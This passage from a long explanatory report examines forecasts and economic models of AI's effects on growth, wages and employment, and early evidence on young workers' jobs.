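Forecasts of the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it has not had one. But this does little to show whose longer-term forecasts are right, because someone who expects AI to automate all office work in 2028 could have made the same prediction for 2026.

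An older analysis from the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, found a similar split in a forecasting tournament with cash prizes. Participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks and, to a lesser extent, overestimated economic indicators. If that tendency persists, it would be reasonable to move the surveys' dates for AI's abilities earlier, and their economic forecasts by less. The revenue figures are a reason not to rely on this tendency, because the forecasters underestimated those too.

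There is also no clearly superior group to defer to. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025.

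### What economists expect from three kinds of progress

A GDP forecast combines a guess about what AI will be able to do with a guess about how that will affect the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey. They assigned a probability to each of three scenarios for 2030, then forecast the economy overall and under each scenario.

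| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; robots that wash dishes as fast as people; taxis that drive anywhere people can | 47.4% |
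| Rapid | Better work than any freelance programmer, paralegal or customer service agent; prize-worthy books; robots that can help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable at it as people are today, but it did not have to be in use. On that basis, the average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress. AI experts (the company and policy groups combined) gave 62% and superforecasters 55%, so the groups disagreed surprisingly little about AI itself.

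They differed more about growth. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual American GDP growth in the second half of the 2040s:

| Group | Overall forecast | If progress by 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |

The economists' overall forecast is above the official and private baselines, which are typically about 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the study of the same title, calculates that the extra point of growth under rapid progress would make the American economy 25% larger by 2050, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. But the United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% in the 1990s, without anything like the AI in the rapid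 scenario.

Economists were more pessimistic about work. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in 2025. Under rapid progress, the median economist expects it to fall to 59.1% by 2030 and 55% by 2050. The economists attribute about half of the fall by 2050, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI, and much of the rest to an ageing population. They also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the nation's wealth in 2050, a share last seen in 1939.

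Many of the economists explained their modest growth forecasts by citing the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity. Others pointed to trade wars, an ageing workforce, and the years it takes to build power stations, data centres and robot factories. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain growth of 10% or more, because none ever has. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

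LEAP's experts were more optimistic when the institute asked them a similar question in June and July 2026. If AI progress is rapid, their median forecast for growth in advanced economies in 2050 is 5%, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. Only some of the panel are economists, and its median forecast is close to the 5.3% that Karger and colleagues got from AI experts.

### Where economists' disagreement comes from

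Two economists can give different growth forecasts because one thinks powerful AI is more likely, or because one thinks it would raise growth more. A variance decomposition measures how much of the spread in a set of forecasts comes from each cause.

Four hypothetical economists all expect 2% growth unless AI progress is rapid. Two give rapid progress a 10% chance and two give it 20%. In each pair, one expects 3% growth if progress is rapid and the other expects 7%. Each economist's overall forecast is an average weighted by probability. For example, the economist in the top left of the table below forecasts 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.1%.

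| | Expects 3% growth if progress is rapid | Expects 7% growth if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of rapid progress | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| 20% chance of rapid progress | 2.2% | 3.0% |

The four forecasts average 2.45%, and their variance (the average squared distance from that figure) is 0.1225. The columns average 2.15% and 2.75%, each 0.3 points from the overall average, so disagreement about the economy contributes 0.3², or 0.09. The rows average 2.3% and 2.6%, each 0.15 points from the overall average, so disagreement about AI contributes 0.15², or 0.0225. In this example, beliefs about the economy account for 73% of the variance and beliefs about AI for 18%. The remaining 8% or so comes from the way the two kinds of belief multiply each other.

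Karger and colleagues found that forecasters disagreed about the long run mainly because they held different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI. They present this as evidence against Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters mostly share the same economic logic and differ over whether transformative AI will arrive. The median forecasts are consistent with their finding. An economist with the median views who became certain of rapid progress would raise the growth forecast for 2050 from 2.5% to only 3.5%, while the range that economists thought plausible under rapid progress ran from 1% to 7%.

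The result depends on who is in the sample. Half of the economists put the chance of rapid progress between about 7% and 20%, so differences in their beliefs about AI could explain little of the variance. If the two economists in the bottom row of the example put it at 90% instead, beliefs about AI would account for 47% of the variance and beliefs about the economy for 32%. A survey that included more people with Kokotajlo's expectations might therefore have supported Cunningham. The study does show that better AI alone would not lead most economists to expect explosive growth. They would need to be persuaded that capable AI can overcome the delays and bottlenecks they describe.

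### Objections to the questions and the sample

Each scenario combines abilities that may arrive years apart. By late 2026 AI had moved beyond the moderate scenario in mathematics, while robots that could tidy an ordinary home were still far off. Karger and colleagues told respondents that progress might be uneven and asked which scenario would be the closest match overall. The economists' 14% is therefore the chance that the rapid scenario fits better than the other two, not that everything in it comes true.

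The researchers also assigned a panel of experts to judge which scenario fits best. Answers to such questions are easy to misreport. In an early LEAP survey, experts predicted what share of panellists would choose each scenario for 2030, and their average for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute at first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress.

An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. Readers pointed out the mistake of treating that share as a probability in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected both the post and the report. The AGI question avoids this confusion because respondents give the probability that a majority will agree. But they still have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology, and a cautious panel might not recognise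 AGI until some years after it existed. The alternative would be an objective test of AGI, but no existing test covers 90% of the tasks in every office job.

Selection is probably the most serious weakness of the economists' study. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only about 3% (147) finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited. Only two of them came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates.

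The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to people from underrepresented continents and levels of experience. This lowered the growth forecasts slightly. It had a larger effect on the forecast for long-run labour force participation, moving it further from today's level, so the 55% participation figure is less secure than the 3.5% growth figure. Weighting cannot correct for traits the researchers did not measure, such as an unusual interest in AI, which people willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI may well have. But eight hours of paid work and checks for contradictory answers should produce better-considered forecasts than a ten-minute questionnaire.

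The survey also closed in February 2026, before the year's advances in mathematics and the sharp rise in AI revenue. This should have only a limited effect on the economists' growth forecasts, since by their figures even certainty about rapid progress would add only about a percentage point.

### The July 2026 letter

On 13 July 2026, Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab released an open letter signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, and by some executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), the signatories wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They named large-scale job losses among the risks and big gains in living standards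 among the opportunities.

The letter and the survey conflict less than they seem to. The signatories wrote "may" and "could" and gave no probabilities. An economist who puts the chance of rapid AI progress at 14% could still sign, because a one-in-seven chance of such an upheaval is reason enough to prepare. The letter is also a petition, so it attracts people who are already concerned, and we can't tell from the number of signatures how many economists declined. It is useful as evidence mainly because it shows that senior economists take the possibility seriously. The survey could not show this because its sample included only two well-known economists.

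The signatories' four-sentence statement called for incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people, but it proposed no specific policies. About 72% of the economists in the survey supported retraining for workers whose jobs are at high risk of automation, while only 14% supported a job guarantee, which 57% of the public favoured. If AI progress were rapid, the economists expected labour force participation to fall by 3.5 percentage points by 2030. They estimated that retraining would raise participation by one point in that scenario, so the policy they favoured most would offset less than a third of the fall.

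## Economic models of output, wages and jobs

The economists in that survey expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid. Economists at Anthropic have published a scenario in which growth reaches 15% by 2030. Economists who build a model have to state each step between what AI can do and what happens to output, wages and jobs, so readers can find the assumptions behind such different figures. The two most important assumptions are how much work AI takes over and how heavily the economy depends on the work that remains.

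### Output as a collection of tasks

Most of these models divide the economy into tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the example of a nurse, who draws blood, bathes patients, charts their vital signs and orders supplies. AI may take over a task (automation), help a person do it faster (augmentation) or leave it unchanged. New tasks can also appear, such as checking how well an AI system sorts incoming patients. Firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper.

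Total output depends on how the tasks fit together. Suppose there are only two kinds of work, cognitive (*C*) and physical (*P*), with equal weight. A standard formula for output *Y* is:

Y = (½ C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ P^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes Y = √(C × P). In this example, *C*, *P* and *Y* all start at 1, and AI multiplies cognitive work by ten while physical work stays the same.

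| Elasticity of substitution | Output after the tenfold rise | Output with unlimited cognitive work | Physical work's share of income after the tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 91% |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit | 50% |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 times | No limit | 9% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the figure in the first row is 1 / (½ × 1/10 + ½), or 1/0.55. More cognitive work shrinks the first term of the denominator towards zero, so output approaches 1 / ½ and can never more than double.

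This is roughly the position of a building firm whose architects suddenly produce ten times as many designs while the number of bricklayers stays the same. The firm would gain a great deal from another bricklayer but almost nothing from another design. In the 0.5 case, the price of cognitive work falls about thirtyfold while its quantity rises tenfold, so total income from it falls by two thirds, whether people or machines do it. As cognitive work becomes unlimited, the share of income going to physical work approaches 100%. Bricklayers receive that income as long as people lay the bricks, but it goes to the owners of robots once robots take over the work.

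The gain also depends on the task's share of spending. At this elasticity, an unlimited supply of a task that accounts for 2% of spending raises output by only about 2%. Estimates of the actual elasticity range from below 1 to above 1, so the evidence does not settle whether the gain has a ceiling.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti's preliminary draft *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) applies this reasoning to American economic history, calling bottleneck tasks "weak links". Within tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. Automation has therefore raised growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. It accounts for about half of past growth, according to a summary by Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series. But the tasks left to people limit total output, and in the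 simulations AI produces explosive growth only after about 75 years.

Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only once machines handle the vast majority of the weak links. The dangers may come sooner, because damaging even one link can do great harm. For example, an AI model that is superhuman only at software could still help somebody hack the financial system.

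Critics of Jones and Tonetti's paper mostly accept its mechanism but dispute its timing. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites the paper's results in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the paper's fastest scenario, machines everywhere improve at the pace of computer chips, and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by then, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. History is a weak guide to how soon automation will come, because past machines took over one kind of task at a time, whereas a single AI model can take on many kinds, though so far mostly cognitive ones.

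### Acemoglu's estimate from 2024

The best-known low estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. It put AI's contribution to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, at no more than about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI takes over, about 4.6%, by the average cost saving, roughly 15%. This rule, known as Hulten's theorem, is accurate for small changes but less so for large ones.

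Both inputs are dated. The cost saving came from experiments in which early chatbots helped people write and answer customers, so it is weak evidence of what agents save when they finish a task alone. The 4.6% relied partly on a study of computer vision, which found that people were still cheaper for most of the visual tasks AI could do. General-purpose language models need less adaptation to each workplace, and the computing power they need for a given level of performance keeps falling quickly. Acemoglu also left out large scientific discoveries made by AI, which is harder to justify after 2026, although a proof does not raise GDP by itself.

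The estimate has not been refuted. AI has had no large effect on GDP so far, but the estimate covers the ten years from 2024, so it could still prove either right or much too low.

### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) extends the task model to include unemployment and a separate wage for each of two groups of workers. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing that AI is important. The paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios.

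The model puts American workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62% of them, and AI directly affects only these. The productivity gain is a product of four numbers. The first is labour's share of income before AI, which is 60% in every scenario. In the "substantial" scenario for 2030, AI can affect 30% of the tasks that people do, people use it 40% of the time on those tasks, and each use raises productivity by 57%, which is 0.45 in natural logarithms:

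0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%

GDP rises by 8.3%, much more than 3%, because higher returns attract investment and the stock of machines, buildings and data centres grows by 14%. Whenever AI automates a task, the whole wage bill for that task moves to the owners of capital, even if the cost saving is small. Some cognitive workers then have to look for other kinds of work. Unemployment rises because cognitive wages adjust slowly and switching is difficult, since a software engineer cannot quickly become an electrician.

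All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. Data on how people use Claude suggest that AI affects 14% of tasks, and Census Bureau surveys of firms suggest that people use it on those tasks about 10% of the time. AI therefore does or assists with about 1.4% of human work in the economy. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, as in the first row of the bottleneck table.

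| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it on them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 120% |
| AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | None |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
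| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, AI reaches 4% of work and adds 0.7% to productivity by 2030. Acemoglu estimates similar effects, but by the mid-2030s.

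The scenarios imply very different rates of adoption. AI's share of work must double about every 28 months to rise from 1.4% in mid-2026 to 4% at the start of 2030. The substantial scenario requires a doubling every 14 months, and the extreme one every nine or ten. AI companies' revenue has recently grown faster than that, but revenue includes spending on experiments and on more expensive models, so it is only a rough guide to how much work AI does.

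### Who gains and loses in the extreme scenario

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost the same as they would have without AI, because their share of income falls from 60% to 45% but the economy is 32% larger. Income from capital rises by 81%. Total pay in cognitive occupations falls by 31%, and total pay in all other occupations rises by nearly the same amount.

The gain is almost three times what cognitive workers lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income and leave the rest of the economy more than 20% ahead. No country has made transfers of that size in response to a new technology. When Chinese imports displaced American factory workers, they mostly went uncompensated.

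The 17.9% unemployment rate depends heavily on how fast wages fall. The paper assumes that each year cognitive wages close half the gap to the level at which everyone would find work, though it notes that economists have no agreed figure for this speed. If wages adjusted at once, they would end up 42% below the no-AI path, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If closing half the gap took seven years, cognitive workers who kept their jobs would earn slightly more than without AI, but 24% of the group would have no work.

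The average wage depends on how easily the economy can add capital. In the extreme scenario, it ends up 9.7% above the no-AI path under the paper's main assumption, 30% above if investors supply any amount of capital at the usual return, and 9% below if capital is scarce.

In the least favourable combination of assumptions, AI is moderately useful and replaces people wherever firms use it, no new tasks appear, and capital is scarce. GDP then rises by 7.2%, but total labour income falls, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain. Economists call this "so-so automation", in which a machine is just cheap enough to replace a worker but does little to enrich anyone else.

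### What the scenarios leave out

Even in the extreme scenario, AI's help with research adds only 0.6% to the economy's stock of ideas by 2030, partly because extra research takes decades to have its full effect. Any feedback from AI improving AI is built into the assumed productivity gains, so the model cannot test Kokotajlo's or Erdil's view of an intelligence explosion. It can only show what would happen to jobs if AI became as useful as assumed and firms adopted it at the assumed pace.

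The model also leaves out recessions, government responses and rapid progress in robots, which is largely why it stops at 2030. According to Anthropic, outside economists who read a draft disagreed about the range of scenarios. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others said the modest one understated what was already visible in the data. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

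Almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. Korinek, now an economist at Anthropic, says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two will show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity are rising. Unrelated economic shocks could hide the early signs.

### What Americans' answers imply

For the same paper, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. About a quarter thought AI could already build and maintain a working software product as well as a skilled professional, and 52% expected it to run a small online business without employees by 2030. While 39% expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, 40% thought it never would.

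The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of eight listed tasks by 2030, but people to use it for only 40% of the work it could do. When Korinek and colleagues ran each respondent's answers through the model, the median result was GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6%, close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic's web presentation rounds these figures up to 10% and about 5%.

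The model derived those economic figures from respondents' answers to questions about AI and job searches; respondents did not forecast the figures themselves. Fewer than a third answered all five questions that the calculation requires. Views also varied widely. About 30% expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half. In the economists' survey, members of the public who were asked directly about growth in the late 2040s gave a median answer of 2.8% a year, well below the 5.3% that the model derives for 2030.

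### How wages can rise while labour's share falls

In all three scenarios the labour share falls and the average wage rises. The average wage is output per hour of work multiplied by the labour share. If workers produce $100 an hour and receive 60%, they earn $60. If automation then raises output to $130 an hour and cuts their share to 50%, they earn $65. If output rises only to $110, they earn $55. When the share falls from 60% to 50%, workers gain only if output per hour grows by more than 20%.

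Autor and Kausik (2026) prove in *Resolving the automation paradox* that, in a competitive economy, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per worker. Handing more tasks to machines spreads the existing capital over more work, which raises wages only if capital is plentiful. They estimate that the labour share is above that level in the United States and 11 other rich countries, so further automation should raise average wages. For the United States, a 1% fall in the share, for example from 60% to 59.4%, goes with a 2.4% rise in wages. They calculate that the falling share produced 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

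That estimate implies much larger wage gains than Anthropic's model does. In the model's substantial scenario, the share falls from 60% to 56.1% and wages are 2.1% higher. Applied to that scenario, the estimate would imply wages about 17% higher.

The 2.4% figure also depends on the units used to measure capital. In the simplest version of the formula, a 1% fall in the labour share raises wages by λ × ln *k* − 1 per cent, where *λ* is the labour share and *k* is capital per hour worked. With a share of 0.6 and capital of $250 an hour, a round figure, wages rise by about 2.3%. With the same capital expressed as 0.25 thousand dollars, they fall by 1.8%. This happens because the formula holds general productivity fixed while the share changes, and that condition means something different in each unit. The theorem and the basic arithmetic still hold, but the 2.4% figure is a weak basis for predicting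 how AI will affect pay.

Autor and Kausik add two limits of their own. If the labour share falls because dominant firms raise prices or hold down pay, wages fall with it. Even when wages rise, a lower labour share increases inequality, because a small part of the population owns most capital. They contrast oil and mineral states run by small elites with Norway, which invests its oil profits in a public fund.

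*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) also finds that AI raises wages, unless it can replace people far more easily than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates mostly describe older machines. AI that could do a whole job would replace people much more easily, and that case matters most for the long run.

The average wage can also rise while employment and total pay fall. Suppose 100 people earn $60,000 each, and automation leaves 30 jobs that pay $90,000. The average wage rises by half, but total pay drops from $6 million to $2.7 million. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, show that this can happen as an economy approaches full automation. Total labour income falls because fewer jobs need a person, while pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

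### When computing can replace any worker

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which automation reaches its limit. Restrepo, an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, defines AGI as the ability of computing to do all economically valuable work, including physical work, at some finite cost. The model also assumes that the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit.

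Some work, such as producing energy or food, is a bottleneck because the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Other work, perhaps live performance or hospitality, is supplementary because growth can continue even if the amount of it stays the same. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because automating it would waste computing power.

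The cost of computing then caps wages. If replacing an hour of a translator's work takes computing power that could otherwise produce $20 of output, no employer will pay a translator more than $20 an hour. But the wage does not fall to zero, because each hour the translator works frees $20 worth of computing for other uses. People whose work remains unautomated earn less than the cap for that work, because firms would automate it if wages rose above the cap.

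Total output becomes a simple sum:

Output = A × (computing power + human work measured in computing power)

*A* is the output that one unit of computing produces. Suppose all human work is equivalent to one unit of computing. When the economy has one unit of actual computing, workers receive half of all income. At nine units they receive 10%, and at 99 units 1%. Their pay in dollars is the same in all three cases, and the owners of computing power receive everything that growth adds, so the labour share approaches zero without wages having to fall.

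Restrepo's own figures suggest how far off that is. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and all the world's computers about 10²¹. Eight billion brains therefore have between 80,000 and 8 million times the computing power of the world's computers. If that computing power tripled every year, computers would catch up in roughly 10 to 15 years, or later if growth slows after 2030. Counting brain operations is a crude way to price work, since a calculator needs far fewer operations than a brain to do sums. But the exercise shows that labour could keep a large share of income even after the invention of AGI, until enough chips exist.

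### Whether workers would be better off

Restrepo argues that total wages after AGI cannot be lower than in a world without computer automation. If they were, a group of workers could withdraw into a zone without AGI, produce as before and earn the old wages. The argument applies to workers as a whole, so particular groups can still lose.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) find this much less certain in *Discussion*, their response to the paper. The paper's comparison is with a world without automation, whereas workers would be moving from today's partly automated economy. Wages have fallen in the past when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Owners of AI might gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their work is worth. The separate zone would also have to compete with the AGI economy for land, energy and minerals. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails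 if such resources are scarce, but expects AGI to help expand their supply.

The effect of AGI on wages depends partly on how it arrives. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful and only a better algorithm is missing, wages can drop suddenly. Workers who do the last task that AI cannot do may earn a large premium because the whole economy needs them, and then lose it as soon as AI can do that task.

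Thompson and colleagues expect people to keep doing many tasks long after AI can technically do them. They cite a study of computer vision that found human labour would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also doubt that computing can replace some work at any price, such as professional sport, which people watch because the athletes are human. Restrepo replies that a large enough advantage in quality would win customers over, since few parents would refuse a much better diagnosis for a sick child just because a machine made it.

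### Physical work and new tasks

AI remains much weaker at robotics than at office work. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds this difference to Restrepo's model by assuming that physical work takes ten million times as much computing to automate as cognitive work. (Moravec's paradox is that computers find perception and movement harder than logic.) In Bara's example, the two kinds of work have equal weight and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. Computing takes over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. In between, workers keep about half of all income.

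The half follows from the elasticity, as in the second row of the bottleneck table. At an elasticity of 0.5, the physical side's share would rise towards 100%. The eight decades follow from an assumption that computing power grows by only 22% a year. If computing power tripled each year, computing would take over cognitive work after about two years and physical work after 17. The example also assumes a workforce of only about 500,000 people. Its dates are therefore not a forecast, but labour does keep a substantial share of income as long as the economy cannot do without physical work and only people can do it. If some essential physical task could never be automated, labour would keep that share permanently.

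New tasks could also preserve labour income. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates that new human tasks roughly offset automation in the United States between 1947 and 1987, but offset only half of it from 1987 to 2017. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that the labour share settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear and about 60% if they fully offset automation. AI that can learn almost any job might also take the new tasks, which would then offset less automation than they did in the past.

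If neither physical work nor new tasks protect labour, most income goes to the owners of scarce equipment. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, distinguish AI software, which developers can copy almost instantly, from the physical capital it runs on, such as chips and robots. While AI is only a tool that needs people, software becomes abundant and its share of income shrinks towards zero, and the rest goes to workers and owners of physical capital. Once AI can do every essential task, physical capital becomes the bottleneck and its share rises towards 100%. Growiec and colleagues conclude that taxing capital, or giving everyone some of it, would reduce inequality more durably than policies aimed at wages.

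### The assumption behind each result

| Model | Decisive assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of work, equal weights | Elasticity of substitution of 0.5 | Unlimited cognitive work only doubles output |
| Jones and Tonetti | People keep essential, slowly improving tasks for a long time | Explosive growth comes about 75 years late |
| Acemoglu | AI takes over 4.6% of work and saves about 15% of its cost | Productivity rises by about 0.7% in ten years |
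| Korinek and colleagues, modest | AI does or assists with 4% of work by 2030 | GDP is 1.6% higher and jobs barely change |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | AI does or assists with 30% of work by 2030 and creates no new human tasks | Growth reaches 15%, and the labour share falls to 45% |
| Autor and Kausik | Competitive markets and plentiful capital per worker | Average wages rise as the labour share falls |
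| Yango | AI replaces people only as easily as standard estimates suggest | AI raises wages |
| Edhan and Hellman | Automation keeps reducing the number of jobs that need a person | Total labour income can shrink while pay in surviving jobs rises |
| Restrepo | Computing can do all work, and its supply grows without limit | Computing costs cap wages, and the labour share approaches zero |
| Bara | Physical work is essential and extremely costly to automate | Labour keeps about half of income during a long transition |
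| *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* | How far new human tasks offset automation | The labour share settles between about 40% and 60% |
| Growiec and colleagues | AI can do every essential task, but needs chips and robots | Owners of physical capital receive nearly all income |

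## What employment, productivity and investment data show so far

American data show no mass unemployment in the almost four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This is consistent with all of Anthropic's scenarios, because they all start with AI doing or assisting with only about 1.4% of human work in mid-2026. Economists have therefore looked for effects in smaller groups, especially workers in their early twenties. They compare occupations that are highly "exposed" to AI with those that are not, so their results depend on how they define exposure.

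### How researchers measure exposure

Many of these studies use a score that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. Hernæs and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, explain how it works. Experts and GPT-4 went through the tasks in each occupation and judged where a language model would cut the time needed by at least half. A task counts in full if the model alone would be enough, and counts half if it would also need extra software:

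Exposure = share of tasks exposed directly + ½ × share exposed only with extra software

Suppose an occupation has ten tasks, of which three are directly exposed and four are exposed only with extra software. The second group counts half, so the occupation's exposure score is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. In Norwegian data, one group of software developers scores 0.77, office clerks 0.60, nurses 0.34 and office cleaners 0.03.

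A high exposure score means that AI could speed up the work, which may lead an employer to hire fewer people or more. The judgements behind these scores date from early 2023, before AI agents were very useful. Other measures use records of what people ask Claude to do. They separate automation, where the user hands over a task, from augmentation, where the user works through it with the model. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combines exposure scores with usage records in a measure called "observed exposure". But records of Claude use include private experiments and failed attempts, and leave out the use of other models.

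Averaging over tasks can also misstate a job's risk. Hernæs and Kostøl cite an argument by Imas and Shukla that the scores understate the risk to jobs built around a few core tasks and overstate it for jobs with many connected tasks. A transcriber whose main task disappears may have no job left, while a nurse who no longer has to write up notes still has plenty to do.

### Unemployment and new graduates

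The newest American study, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland on 9 November, reports that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not leaving or losing jobs any faster.

Slower hiring can raise unemployment even if layoffs don't increase. If 1% of workers become unemployed and a quarter of the unemployed find work each month, the unemployment rate settles at 3.8%. If only a fifth find work, it settles at 4.8%.

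On 14 October the Yale Budget Lab reported no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The lab also found no clear shift in the mix of occupations with AI's arrival.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, came to a similar conclusion in July. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Fortune* that McCrory found unemployment had not worsened among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate, relative to workers in less exposed jobs. McCrory saw weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs, but does not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by mid-2027. Part of the disagreement with Kaymak may come from the measures, since Kaymak's is based on what AI can do and McCrory's on what people use it for.

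McCrory's finding fits poorly with the warnings of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The forecast runs until 2030, so it could still come true, but there was little sign of that by the summer of 2026.

Recent graduates should be among the first to suffer if firms cut back on junior staff. The Stanford economics institute SIEPR puts their unemployment rate at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. Linking this rise to AI requires showing that graduates fared worse than people whom AI affects less. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a national household survey to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with the same age group in the previous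 four summers, with older graduates, and with young people without degrees. It found no significant relative increase in unemployment, even after counting graduates who wanted a job but had not started looking.

Unemployment rates don't show when graduates settle for worse jobs. In Fairlie and Wu's data, a computing graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed. The Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) also measures earnings, and ranks graduates by how exposed their degree subject is to AI. Among the most exposed, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

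### A 19% gap in payroll records

Much of the concern about young workers began with *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. The records cover millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened*, uses data through June 2026.

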